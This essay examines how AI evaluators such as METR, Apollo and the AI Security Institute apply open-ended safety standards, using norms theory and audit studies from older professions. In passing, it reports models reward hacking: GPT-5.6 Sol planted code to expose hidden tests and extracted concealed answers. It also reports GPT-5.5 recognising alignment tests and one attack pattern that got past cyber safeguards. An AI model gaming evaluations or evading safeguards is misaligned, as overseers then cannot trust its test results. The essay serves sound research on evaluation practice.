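# Professional norms and shared standards among AI auditors and evaluators

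## What AI evaluators judge, and why written standards leave room for judgement

An AI evaluator is a person or organisation that tests an AI system, or examines the safety practices of the company developing it, and reports what it finds. Developers do much of this work themselves. A third-party evaluator is neither the developer nor a customer of the system under review. In September 2026 executives of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed a White House document promising to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator" on their safety practices. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*, Andrew Freedman, head of the nonprofit Fathom, counts only a few dozen such organisations worldwide, and evaluators say no common standard governs how they work with the companies or what goes into their reports.

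Companies, professional bodies and governments have written standards for AI safety. Many depend on words such as "appropriate", and whoever applies the standards has to decide what those words mean.

### Who evaluates, and what

Several of the best-known evaluators are research organisations. METR, a nonprofit, measures the length of tasks AI systems can finish on their own and reviews developers' reports on their own risks. Apollo Research focuses on scheming, which its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) defines as models covertly subverting their developers in pursuit of unintended goals. Transluce, another nonprofit, agreed in November 2026 to look for gaps in OpenAI's own tests of alignment (whether a model does what its developers intend), according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

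Other evaluators are ordinary businesses. Vals AI builds benchmarks (sets of test tasks with a scoring method) and keeps the tasks private so that developers cannot train on them. It announced $40 million of venture funding in August 2026. The consulting firm Accenture, which owns the British AI company Faculty, agreed in September 2026 to evaluate Anthropic from the inside. Algorithm-audit firms such as BABL AI come from an older line of work, checking hiring software and similar systems for bias. Governments also have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute has been building a team since November 2023. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (2026) has ten members, including the UK, the United States, the European Union, Kenya and Singapore.

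AI evaluators judge different things. A capability test measures what a system can do, for instance by hiding a string of text on a target computer and seeing whether the model can break in and retrieve it. A behaviour test examines what the model does when it has a choice. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) describes a behaviour test in which Apollo Research let GPT-5.5 understand that high scores might lead its developer to remove the model's knowledge or block its release. The model still answered correctly, but this is less reassuring than it looks. Apollo also read the model's reasoning and found moderate or stronger signs that it knew this was an alignment test in 52% of those samples, against none in the comparison condition.

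A review of safeguards covers the filters and refusals around a model. In its tests of GPT-5.5, the AI Security Institute found a single attack pattern that got past the safeguards on every malicious cyber query OpenAI had provided. An audit of a company's practices looks beyond the model, for example at whether the company monitors every place where it runs its own systems. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, from September 2026, notes that third parties have mostly tested models through external interfaces before release, although the risks depend on how developers use and govern those models internally. That mismatch is the main argument for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer with access to its systems, records or staff.

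"Audit" is a narrower term than "evaluation". *Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes an audit as a comparison of a product's behaviour with clearly articulated expectations, standards and claims. An AI auditor, then, is an evaluator who judges whether a system or developer meets stated criteria, so the quality of an audit depends on the quality of its criteria.

### Rules, open-ended provisions and norms

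Some requirements fix in advance what counts as meeting them. Under the EU's AI Act, as the law firm BCLP summarises it, a developer must report within two days if its model has led to a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, and within five days of a serious cybersecurity breach. The deadline is a precise rule: anyone with a calendar can check it. (Whether a given disruption was "irreversible" is another matter, so even this requirement is precise only in part.)

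Open-ended provisions require judgement from whoever applies them. Signatories to the European Commission's (2025) voluntary Code of Practice for developers accept that "appropriate measures" will often mean adopting "at least the state of the art". Someone has to decide what the state of the art currently is and whether a particular test reached it.

A professional norm is a shared expectation among practitioners about how to do their work, which they uphold through approval, reputation or exclusion rather than law. For example, Apollo Research's *Our Norms on Security, Science Communication and Conflicts of Interest* (2025) commits the organisation to recusing anyone with a financial interest in a company from evaluating it. Although this commitment is written and quite exact, it is still a norm because Apollo would lose standing for a breach rather than be fined.

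A requirement can be binding without being definite. NTIA's *Role of Standards* (2024), from the US telecommunications agency, explains that standards bodies write requirements with "shall" and guidelines with "should", but "developers shall take appropriate measures" would be binding and still leave open which measures are appropriate. According to the agency, many technical standards leave questions open because the bodies that write them hesitate to settle disputes about values. They may specify how to measure a risk without saying how much of it is too much. A company can fully comply with such a standard and still run a risk that nobody outside the company would accept.

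### One judgement from start to finish

On 26 June 2026, METR (2026) published an evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, concluding that the model did not meet the "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework. The Preparedness Framework is a frontier safety framework, a developer's published policy on which capabilities or risks trigger which safeguards. A capability threshold is a level of ability that triggers further safeguards or decisions. METR had to work out how to apply the criterion OpenAI had written.

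METR first had to choose what to test. Written standards can narrow this choice. The EU Code singles out four categories of risk, which the Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) lists as chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear harm; loss of control; offensive cyber capability; and harmful manipulation. But an evaluator who knows that loss of control matters must still decide which tasks to set. METR used its existing suite of software tasks and concentrated on capability rather than alignment, because it thinks capability is the more important limit on catastrophic loss-of-control risk in current models. Another competent evaluator might disagree. Barnett and Thiergart (2024) argue in *Declare and Justify* that all such tests rest on assumptions that the evaluator has thought of the relevant threats, that the test tasks are fair proxies for them, and that the testing drew out what the model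 can do. They say many of these assumptions cannot currently be justified well.

Drawing out what a model can do is called elicitation, and the evaluator must decide how hard to try. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarises the EU Code as requiring signatories to use at least state-of-the-art methods, matched to the abilities of the people who might misuse the model. This requirement doesn't set an amount of effort, and effort changes results. When the UK institute raised the computing budget in a cyber test from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes), performance improved by up to 59% and was still climbing at 100 million. OpenAI recommends that evaluators describe such a score as a lower bound.

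Results also depend on the harness, the software that gives the model its tools, keeps track of its work and lets it retry. OpenAI gave METR a guide to setting up Codex, OpenAI's own coding harness, and asks outside evaluators to run at least a baseline with it. METR usually reuses a small set of general harnesses across developers' models, which keeps results comparable but may understate what a particular model can do with a better harness. Evaluators who tune the setup on the same tasks they use for the final test will overstate the model's ability. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* describes using separate tasks for tuning and testing as standard practice in machine learning, the field in which most evaluators trained and from which they inherited this norm.

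Time limits what evaluators can test. The institute's most thorough tier of testing, which includes full expert attacks on the model and sometimes trials with human participants, can take several weeks. Dave Kasten of Palisade Research, which studies AI capabilities, told NPR that outside evaluators often get 10 to 14 days' notice before a public release.

GPT-5.6 Sol was hard to score because the result depended almost entirely on how METR treated the runs in which the model cheated. METR reports a model's "50% time horizon", which is the task length at which the model is predicted to succeed half the time. It measures task length by how long the task takes a person, and makes the prediction by fitting a curve to the model's successes and failures on tasks of different lengths. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had evaluated on the same harness. In some submissions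 it planted code to reveal a task's hidden tests, and in another task it extracted concealed source code that contained the expected answer.

| Treatment of cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | over 270 hours | beyond the suite's reliable range |

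Each way of scoring a run in which the model cheated has a flaw. Counting it as a failure may understate the model's ability, because the model might have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as a success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding such runs left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate. METR also believes that the wording of prompts and task instructions affects how often models cheat, so an evaluator who used different wording might have seen less cheating.

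METR put the 11.3-hour estimate first because that was its "standard methodology", in other words its custom. It had made a similar choice with GPT-5.4, where the estimate fell from roughly 13 hours to about 6 after human reviewers disqualified some successes. OpenAI recommends that evaluators report which successes they disqualified and why, but that still leaves evaluators to decide what counts as cheating.

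METR then had to decide whether it had enough evidence. It did not consider any of the three numbers from the time-horizon test a robust measurement, so it based its conclusion on other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, and on the long-run trend in AI capabilities. Both suggested that the model was not far beyond its rivals. This seems a reasonable inference, but it relies partly on figures from the company under review. It also falls short of the goal the AI Security Institute set out before 2025, which was to define in advance which test results would count as crossing a threshold.

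The evidence on behaviour needed even more interpretation. METR treated the model's overt cheating, and OpenAI's detection and reporting of misbehaviour, as a mildly good sign, reasoning that a company that catches this would probably catch something worse. It added that it might worry more if future models showed much less misbehaviour, since they could have learned to hide it. A low count of bad behaviour can therefore support opposite conclusions, depending on what the evaluator believes about the test. Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, has described two ways to find out whether an alignment test would catch a misaligned model: check whether the model can fool the test, or plant bad behaviour in similar models and see whether the test finds it. Redwood argues that neither kind of work currently gives strong support for relying on such a test.

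Finally, METR had to choose how to word its conclusion. It wrote that it did "not believe" the model met the threshold, which is weaker than saying that the model was safe. This is in line with the UK institute's view that the science is too young for evaluators to certify safety. METR lacked full editorial control, the power to decide what its report says and whether to publish it, because its non-disclosure agreement gave OpenAI the legal right to block conclusions that depended on non-public information. In practice, an "informal understanding" limited OpenAI's review to confidentiality, and METR says it changed no conclusion, takeaway or tone as a result of that review. METR told readers not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

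### Agreement, accuracy and independence

If ten evaluators had received METR's data and followed its convention on cheating, all ten would have reported about 11.3 hours. The matching reports would show that the evaluators shared a convention, but would add no evidence about the model or whether the figure was accurate. Agreement is still worth having, because without it the verdict on a developer's model depends on which evaluator the developer hires.

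The US National Institute of Standards and Technology has regularly tested commercial face-recognition systems since 2002 and published the results. Raji and colleagues report that the tests did not measure differences between demographic groups until 2019, and so for years they missed that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times more often than white men. Raji and colleagues link the change to *Gender Shades*, an audit by outsiders who had a different view of what to measure. By 2024 the NTIA was citing the same testing programme with approval for identifying differences in accuracy by race and gender.

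Independence is freedom from ties and pressures that would give an evaluator a reason to favour one conclusion. It guards against only one source of error, so an independent evaluator can still pick the wrong tasks. The term is also open-ended. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) rules out evaluators who hold equity in the company or depend on it financially or operationally. An open letter, the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), also rules out "other significant commercial business" with frontier AI companies. Accenture, one of Anthropic's evaluators, has a separate arrangement with Anthropic to promote its tools to businesses, and the letter leaves readers to judge whether that is "significant". Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) focuses instead on control. It criticises OpenAI's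 arrangements with the assessors announced that November, because OpenAI can choose which of its staff some of them speak to and withhold some of the material.

Where the written texts gave no answer, the GPT-5.6 Sol evaluation relied on METR's habits and OpenAI's restraint. Other evaluators have different habits, and not every developer will show restraint when a finding costs it money. What settles a question that a written standard leaves open, and when should people who cannot rerun the tests trust the result?

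## Theories of how norms guide judgement, and when they should work

When the written standard leaves a question open, an evaluator can work out an answer from scratch, do what colleagues usually do, or give the answer the client would prefer. Economists, philosophers and sociologists have studied this choice for decades, mostly in law, medicine and finance. Their theories help to predict when a shared norm should make evaluators' conclusions accurate rather than just consistent with each other, though they can't establish how AI evaluators actually behave.

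### Deciding in advance or case by case

A legislature can forbid driving faster than 55 miles an hour, or it can forbid driving at an excessive speed and leave a court to decide afterwards what was excessive. Lawyers call the first a "rule" and the second a "standard", although AI safety standards contain both. Kaplow (1992), in *Rules Versus Standards*, treats the difference as one of timing. Someone works out what a rule requires before people act, and what a standard requires afterwards. He argues that the law's level of detail is a separate matter. A rule can be a single number or a hundred pages of exceptions, and a court applying a standard can weigh few facts or many.

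Precise rules take more work to write because their authors have to study the problem beforehand. Open-ended provisions take more work to apply because everyone who wants to obey them, and every judge, has to study the problem again. Precise rules therefore save work overall when similar cases come up often. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a precise rule takes 100 days of expert work to write and one day to apply to each case, while an open-ended provision takes 10 days to write and four days per case. The rule takes less work overall once there are more than 30 cases. If the technology changes so fast that experts must rewrite the rule every year, it needs more than 30 cases a year. There might easily be that many cases involving hiring software, but probably not involving the few AI models that come near the most serious capability thresholds.

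Rules also affect conduct. Kaplow points out that people are more likely to act as the law intends if they can easily find out what it requires. A developer that must report an incident within two days can build a procedure around the deadline, but one that must test "appropriately" has to guess what a reviewer will accept. Because the developer knows its own systems and costs far better than the reviewer does, it is also well placed to argue afterwards that whatever it did was appropriate.

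In this scheme, professional norms settle the open question in advance without anyone drafting a rule. METR, for example, customarily counts a run as a failure if the model cheated. OpenAI could have predicted this before the test, and METR didn't have to rethink it for each model. These benefits depend on evaluators keeping to the custom, though, and nobody can take them to court if they don't.

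### Why people keep to a norm

Cristina Bicchieri's *The Rules We Live By*, the first chapter of her 2006 book *The Grammar of Society*, explains norms by what people expect of one another. By her definition, a social norm exists in a group when enough members know that a rule applies to a kind of situation and prefer to follow it, provided they expect enough others to follow it and believe that enough others expect them to do so. Some people must also believe that others may reward them or punish them through gossip, censure or exclusion. People whose preference depends on these conditions would stop following the rule if they came to think that everyone else had stopped.

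Her definition covers situations where people's interests partly conflict, and her main example is the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate. If both do, each gets 3; if neither does, each gets 1; and if only one does, the cooperator gets 0 and the other gets 4. Two evaluators face a similar choice if they are competing for work from a developer that wants the power to block unfavourable findings. If both refuse, the developer has to hire one of them without that power, and evaluators as a group do well. If only one refuses, the other gets the contract. A purely self-interested evaluator agrees to the developer's demand whatever the rival does.

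An evaluator who follows a norm ranks the outcomes differently, from best to worst: both refuse, both give way, only the rival refuses, and only the evaluator refuses. The evaluator now wants to do whatever the rival does, so the game has two stable outcomes, one where both refuse and one where both give way. Which one they reach depends on what each expects of the other. Evaluators therefore have good reason to publish their codes even when the codes carry no penalties, because a public commitment changes what rivals expect. It also means that one well-known case of giving way could undo the norm even among people whose values haven't changed.

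Bicchieri separates social norms from conventions such as driving on the right, which nobody gains by breaking. Many of the evaluators' technical habits are conventions in her sense. If everyone reports a 50% time horizon, an evaluator has little to gain from reporting a 47% one. Following norms of candour and independence means giving up money or access, so those norms need much more support. A community could therefore use very uniform methods and still be quite unreliable about telling clients bad news.

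People also follow norms without thinking about them, by comparing a new situation with familiar ones and doing what is normal there. An evaluator from academic machine learning may treat the task as scoring a model, while an accountant may treat it as verifying the developer's claims. Each could follow a respectable norm without noticing that another one applied. Bicchieri thinks people are more likely to deliberate when they are accountable for a choice and its consequences are serious, which is an argument for making evaluators write down their reasons.

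People can overestimate how widely a norm is followed or supported. When behaviour is private, they judge compliance by its visible effects, so they can go on believing in a norm that few still follow. Bicchieri suspects that such norms last longer than others, then decay quickly once the extent of the breaches becomes public. A group may also keep a norm that most members dislike, because each member takes the others' compliance as a sign of approval. Psychologists call this pluralistic ignorance. Bicchieri cites a similar misjudgement among landlords in Oregon in the early 1970s. All those interviewed said they would rent to an unmarried couple, but they guessed that only half of other landlords would. Similarly, evaluators could each think ten days too short for a serious test but assume that their colleagues are content with it.

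Some people avoid situations in which a norm would bind them. The Ik, starving hunter-gatherers studied by the anthropologist Colin Turnbull, repaired leaking roofs at night so that no neighbour could offer help and create a debt. Similarly, an evaluator who would feel bound to publish an alarming result can choose not to run the test that might produce it, which keeps the public uninformed without breaking the norm.

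A norm's survival is weak evidence in its favour. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Norms*, norms usually arise for reasons other than their usefulness, and many persist even though they are inefficient or unpopular.

### Who gets to judge, and what an audit checks

Bicchieri takes the group and its situations as given, while sociologists of the professions study how a group wins the right to make the judgement. Andrew Abbott's *The System of Professions* (1988) describes professions as competing for "jurisdiction", the recognised right to handle a kind of problem. A profession defends its claim with abstract knowledge that lets members diagnose a case and reason about what to do. Cheaper workers may take over the work if it becomes so routine that anyone can do it from a checklist, and the profession loses credibility if the work is so obscure that outsiders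 can't see why it should succeed. Researchers, accountants and consultants now compete over AI evaluation, and each group stands to gain if evaluations use the methods it already knows. Evaluators who say that a question needs expert judgement may be right, but they also benefit if others accept that claim.

Eliot Freidson was more sympathetic. In *Professionalism: The Third Logic* (2001), he defended professional control as an alternative to control by customers or managers. He argued that some work requires discretion that no rule can capture, and that the people best able to supervise it are others who do it. His earlier research complicates this argument. In *Doctoring Together* (1975), he found that physicians in a large group practice had the expertise to spot bad work, but knew surprisingly little about one another's performance and were reluctant to confront colleagues whose work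 they thought poor.

In *The Audit Society*, Power (1999) argues that the public expects more from audits than auditors can deliver. Auditors can't inspect everything, so they often check whether an organisation has its own control procedures and whether its records indicate that staff followed them. The audit reassures the public, although nobody may have examined what people were worried about. Meanwhile, the organisation reshapes its work to make it easier to audit.

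For example, an auditor of an AI company might confirm that it has a policy on monitoring its internal models, a named manager in charge and a record of quarterly meetings. These checks don't show whether the monitoring would catch a misbehaving model. Checking controls can still be a sensible way to save effort, because an auditor can learn something about the risk by planting a fault and seeing whether the controls find it. Power's criticism applies when nobody ever runs such a test.

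Raji and colleagues describe a similar problem in audits of companies' environmental, social and governance records. These audits cover topics ranging from carbon emissions to executive pay, and their criteria are so loose that a certificate may mean very little.

### Reputation, and how clients can exploit it

An evaluator who softens a conclusion may win the next contract but risks its good name. As an illustration, let B be the gain from leniency, p the chance that someone exposes the leniency, and V the reputation the evaluator then loses. Candour pays when

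p × V > B

With V = 10 and B = 1, an evaluator who cares only about money and standing does better by being lenient if p, the chance of exposure, is below 0.1.

Exposure may also take years, which weakens the threat. If it takes five years and the evaluator discounts the future at 10% a year, a loss of 10 is worth about 6.2 today, and p must exceed roughly 0.16. A non-disclosure agreement lowers p. A client that supplies most of the evaluator's income raises B. V depends on whose opinion matters to the evaluator. If developers choose the evaluators, a reputation for leniency could even attract business.

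The calculation leaves out honest mistakes. If the public can't tell a mistake from a favour, it will punish both, so the incentive to be candid depends on how much leniency adds to the risk of losing one's reputation. If a candid evaluator already has a 5% chance of losing its reputation through bad luck, candour is the better choice only if a lenient evaluator's risk is above 15%. Evaluators who publish their methods and data make mistakes and favours easier to tell apart, because readers can see whether a surprising conclusion followed from the usual procedure.

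Economists developed fuller models of this kind for credit-rating agencies, whose fees came from the issuers of the securities they rated. *Rating the Raters* (Mathis, McAndrews and Rochet, 2009) found that reputation keeps an agency honest only if enough of its income comes from work other than rating complex products. Otherwise, the agency eventually does better by exploiting the reputation it has built. *The Credit Ratings Game* (Bolton, Freixas and Shapiro, 2012) adds that agencies are more likely to inflate ratings in a boom, when more investors take ratings at face value. Both are theoretical results that depend on assumptions about what investors notice. For AI evaluators, the other income would presumably need to come from governments, insurers or anyone else who wants an accurate answer, because more work for the same developer would increase their dependence on it.

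A developer can mislead the public even if every evaluator is honest. Suppose three evaluators each have a 30% chance of missing a real danger, and their errors are independent. A developer who hires one at random gets a falsely reassuring report 30% of the time. A developer who hires all three and publishes only the most favourable report gets one about 66% of the time, because the chance that all three notice the danger is 0.7 × 0.7 × 0.7, or about 34%. Economists call this ratings shopping. Skreta and Veldkamp, in *Ratings Shopping and Asset Complexity* (2009), showed that it becomes more tempting as assets become more complex, because honest ratings then differ more and the best of them is further from the truth. This is relevant to frontier AI models, which are among the most complex products.

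Requiring developers to disclose every evaluation they commission would largely remove this advantage. Companies' control over publication is a problem in algorithm audits. Raji and colleagues use the consultancy ORCAA's audit of the hiring-software company HireVue to show that a company can manipulate hired consultants' work when it manages how the results reach the public.

### What several opinions are worth

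Readers who do see every report can still give too much weight to the number of evaluators who agree. As a final illustration, take n evaluators whose estimates are equally noisy, and let r be the correlation between any two evaluators' errors. Their average is as precise as the average of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent estimates. Four evaluators with r = 0.5 are worth 4 / 2.5, or 1.6. The formula comes from comparing variances, a measure of how widely estimates scatter. If one estimate has variance σ², the average of n correlated estimates has variance σ²(1 + (n − 1)r) / n, while the average of m independent ones has variance σ² / m. Setting the two equal and solving for m gives the result.

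Adding more evaluators of the same sort soon adds little. At a correlation of r = 0.5, even a hundred evaluators are slightly less informative than two independent ones. At r = 0.1, four are about as informative as 3.1 independent ones, so a small group with varied methods can be more informative than a large one that shares a test suite, a harness and the developer's figures.

Averaging estimates does not remove a bias they all share. If the answers to a shared set of test tasks leak into a model's training data and make every estimate of its time horizon an hour too high, the average of a thousand estimates will also be an hour too high. Evaluators whose errors are highly correlated agree more often, but their agreement is weaker evidence that they are right.

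### The case against rules and the case against norms

Precise rules encourage people to satisfy their wording. Raji and colleagues mention Clearview AI, a face-recognition company that claimed 100% accuracy across all demographic groups using an American Civil Liberties Union methodology. A good score on that test did not address the legal and ethical objections to how the company had collected people's faces. AI developers have another way to game a test, since they can train a model on the tasks that will decide whether it passes. Rules can also encourage the box-ticking Power describes, in which staff produce the required document and consider the risk dealt with.

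Fixed tests also go out of date. Manheim, Martin and colleagues (2024) argue in *The Necessity of AI Audit Standards Boards* that writing more static audit standards for AI is actively harmful, because the standards multiply, conflict and go unheeded. ChatGPT's underlying models and then its modes of interaction changed in less than a year. In early 2023, programs such as AutoGPT combined several instances of a model to carry out multi-stage projects, which people had assumed models that only output text couldn't do. The risk can change even if the model doesn't. For example, a coding model that is no help to a bioterrorist today could become dangerous as biological design tools improve.

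These examples make a strong case against fixed lists of tests but a weaker one against rules in general, because a reporting deadline or a ban on evaluators holding a developer's shares doesn't become obsolete when a new model comes out. Manheim and colleagues propose a standing board that would keep revising the standards, as such bodies do in accounting. This would help keep the standards current, but the board's members would then make the contested judgements, and industry could try to capture them. The paper cites the capture of pharmaceutical regulation as a warning.

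Norms have similar faults. They also become obsolete, and nobody is responsible for revising them. People can game them because their exact requirements are unwritten, so an evaluator can describe almost any departure as a matter of judgement. Following norms can also become box-ticking, as with the paragraph on limitations that every report includes but few people read.

Norms have some worse faults than rules do. Anyone can read a rule and criticise it, but newcomers and outsiders may not discover a norm until they have broken it. Insiders also decide what the norm is and whether a colleague has breached it, and they may put the wrong people's interests first. Raji and colleagues say that companies that make policing software put the police who use it ahead of the communities whose safety it affects. Norms also give little protection to someone under pressure. It is easier to tell an important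 client that the law requires a finding to appear in the report than to say that colleagues would disapprove of leaving it out.

Norms work well in cases nobody foresaw. Anyone writing a precise rule on time horizons would have had to anticipate cheating on the scale of GPT-5.6 Sol's, whereas practitioners guided by norms could respond within days.

Older fields of auditing use both written rules and professional judgement. Raji and colleagues found that nearly all the audit programmes they surveyed, from organic food to financial accounts, had specific standards to limit what the auditor judges. This suggests that AI auditing could also divide decisions between the two. Written rules seem better suited to ownership, disclosure and deadlines, where the right answer changes slowly and the temptation to bend it is strong. Practitioners will probably still decide which threats to test and how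 hard to push a model for some time, and the quality of their norms matters most in those decisions.

### Five conditions for reliable norms

Taken together, these theories suggest that people outside the profession can rely on its norms under five conditions.

1. Errors come to light. Someone has to be able to repeat the work, inspect the records or compare the conclusion with later events. Otherwise p stays low, and a norm can survive in name after practitioners have stopped following it.
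2. The reviewer does not depend on the reviewed. This covers income, future contracts and access, and also the power to choose the reviewer or hold back the report. Experiments can test whether dependence affects even reviewers who mean to be fair.
3. The community is diverse enough for errors to differ. The number of evaluators matters less than whether they have different training, tools and ideas about what could go wrong.
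4. Practitioners share a method that somebody has checked against outcomes. Without the check, a shared method brings only agreement.
5. Breaches carry a cost. Colleagues, clients or the public must be willing to act on what they learn, which Freidson's physicians mostly weren't.

Norms depend on these conditions to different degrees. A convention for scoring test runs depends mainly on the fourth condition, because nobody has much reason to break it. A norm of reporting bad news to a paying client depends heavily on exposure, independence and penalties. Catastrophic risks make the fourth condition unusually hard to meet, because there are no past catastrophes to check a method against. Evaluators therefore need substitutes, such as the planted-behaviour checks that Redwood Research describes.

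The conditions can also conflict. In a small community, everyone hears about a breach and can shun the offender, but members who learned from one another are likely to make the same mistakes. In a larger and more varied community, errors are more independent, but developers can more easily find a favourable reviewer. Sharing a method makes evaluators' errors more correlated, even when someone has checked the method carefully. A sensible compromise would be for evaluators to agree on how to record and report results but deliberately vary the threats they look for and the tasks they set.

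## Experiments and field data on auditors in older professions

The five conditions for reliable norms are predictions, and AI evaluation is too new for them to have been tested thoroughly. Pollution auditors, accountants, car inspectors and factory inspectors have worked for decades under different arrangements, so researchers can compare what they report when the client pays with what they report when someone else does. Occasionally, researchers can also check the reports against the correct results.

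### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

In 1996 the High Court of the Indian state of Gujarat introduced a yearly environmental audit for plants likely to pollute heavily. Each plant hired and paid an audit firm, whose staff visited for about a day in each of three seasons, measured pollution and reported to the state regulator. On paper, the scheme had safeguards: audit teams needed technical qualifications and had to renew their certificates every two years, no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row, and the regulator could strike off a firm that filed inaccurate reports.

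Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, found that these safeguards had achieved little. Before their experiment, regulators, auditors and plants all told them the audits were unreliable. Plants reported paying about 24,000 rupees (roughly $480) for an audit, but a proper audit of a textile plant, the most common kind in the sample, cost about 40,000. At that price, many auditors can't have been taking all the readings they reported.

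The researchers and the regulator tried out a different system for two years at 233 plants, chosen at random from 473 around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The other 240 carried on as before. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees, which covered the average cost of the work and left a small profit.
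- Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced repeat visits, called back-checks, to verify a random 20% of readings. They measured the same pollutants at the same places, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the back-checks. The least accurate quarter received 35,000 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the most accurate half 52,500.

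Near the end of the second year, the researchers also commissioned back-checks at some plants in the old system, without warning the auditors. This let the researchers compare audit reports with independent measurements in both groups.

The legal limit for suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant made up of small particles and droplets, was 150 milligrams per cubic metre. Auditors in the old system reported that 7% of plants exceeded it, but the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors favoured readings slightly under the limit, which cleared the plant without being suspiciously low. The table gives the share of readings between 75% and 100% of the limit.

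| System | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Old | 73% | 19% |
| New | 39% | 14% |

Across all pollutants, auditors in the old system overstated the share of readings within the legal limits by about 29 percentage points, compared with about 5 points in the new system, a fall of roughly 80%. False reporting continued under the new system, as the gap between 39% and 14% shows, but few reforms have such a large effect.

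Plants in the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audits, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower. Nearly all of this came from water pollution, and the change in air pollution was too small to distinguish from chance. The share of readings within the legal limits hardly moved, because the dirtiest plants made most of the cuts. Those plants faced the greatest risk of severe penalties. When the regulator's own inspectors found readings more than ten times the limit, it threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70% of cases, compared with less than 10% of cases where readings were under one and a half times the limit. The average also depends heavily on a few very dirty plants. When Duflo and colleagues capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated fall shrank to 0.11 standard deviations, although they give reasons for thinking the extreme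 readings were genuine.

Every plant in the new system received the whole package, so the experiment can't show which part made auditors more honest. The sample was too small to test the parts separately, and Duflo and colleagues doubt that some of them would work alone. If plants still chose their auditors, a reputation for leniency would still be valuable even with back-checks. If auditors were randomly assigned but paid the old fees, they couldn't afford to take the measurements. Without back-checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant. In the inequality p × V > B, the package both raised p, the chance of exposure, and lowered B, the gain from leniency.

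Some evidence suggests what the separate effects were, but none of it comes from random assignment. Reported pollution in the new system jumped by 0.26 standard deviations relative to the old one at the start of the second year, when pay for accuracy began, but anything else that changed for those plants then could have caused the jump. Audit firms with a recently back-checked client also became more accurate at plants in the old system, perhaps because they realised those might be checked too.

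Some audit firms worked in both systems at once, including 15 of the 34 in the second year. The same firm's readings were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance at plants in the new system. The individual auditors may have differed, since a firm could have several teams, but they shared a trade and an employer. These firms reported much more truthfully where the new system rewarded it, although no one had first reformed the profession's values. This suggests that a culture of false reporting was not the main obstacle, since it should have led the firms to report falsely in both systems.

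Two years is a short time, however, and Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might eventually start colluding with auditors. Honest auditors also can't help with plants that avoid the audit. Roughly 30% of plants in each group filed no audit in a given year, and the dirtiest plants in the old system seem to have been especially likely not to file.

### Bias that the auditor doesn't notice

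In *Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias*, Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman (2010) tested whether professionals favour their clients even when they mean to be objective. They gave 139 auditors from one of America's four largest accounting firms five short cases to judge, and analysed the answers of the 130 who didn't later withdraw. Each case involved a question that the accounting rules did not clearly settle, such as when a company should record revenue. Half the auditors read that the company had hired them as its external auditor. The rest read that they were working for an outside investor who was thinking of buying into it.

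Auditors working for the company approved its accounting 29% of the time, against 21% for those working for the investor. Each auditor judged five cases, so the difference is less than half a case per auditor. It is still striking because the manipulation was so slight. The company was fictional, and no auditor would ever meet the client, lose a fee or have to defend the decision. Neither years of experience nor working out their own answer before seeing the company's made a difference. The latter result is discouraging for anyone who hopes that evaluators can protect themselves by forming an independent view first.

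The cases had no agreed right answer, so the result doesn't show which group judged better. The groups may have differed because working for an investor made auditors too strict, not because working for the company made them too lenient. The participants also had unusual reason to be on their guard. The consent form was titled "Auditor independence and bias", and they had recently joined from Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that shut down after its conviction for obstructing justice. They rejected the company's accounting in nearly three quarters of cases, whereas real auditors overwhelmingly endorse their clients' accounts.

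Moore and colleagues then tested whether people could set the bias aside when they were paid to do so. In an experiment with 112 members of the public, mostly in their twenties, one person advised the buyer of a company and another advised the seller. The advisers gave valuations that both sides saw, and then each gave the experimenter a private one. They earned an extra $3 if their private valuation was within $3 million of $14 million, the value estimated by eight professors of accounting and finance. Advisers who had only been slanting their valuations for the client therefore had a reason to stop. The private valuations were still biased, and the researchers concluded that the advisers believed them.

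The sums were small, and the participants weren't professionals. But if professional bias is often sincere, penalties for lying will only partly remove it, because people can't avoid a bias they don't know they have. The results from Gujarat are compatible with this. Random assignment and central payment removed much of the relationship between auditor and plant, so the reform may have reduced sincere bias as well as deliberate fraud. Back-checks would catch both, since they detect errors in readings regardless of the auditor's motive.

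### Does it help to disclose the conflict?

Disclosure is the usual remedy for a conflict of interest when nobody wants to end the profitable relationship behind it. Loewenstein, Cain and Sah observe in *The Limits of Transparency* that nearly every conflict-of-interest policy includes disclosure, however much the policies differ otherwise. The idea is that readers who know about a conflict will discount what they read. AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's 2025 standard for third-party evaluations, also relies on disclosure.

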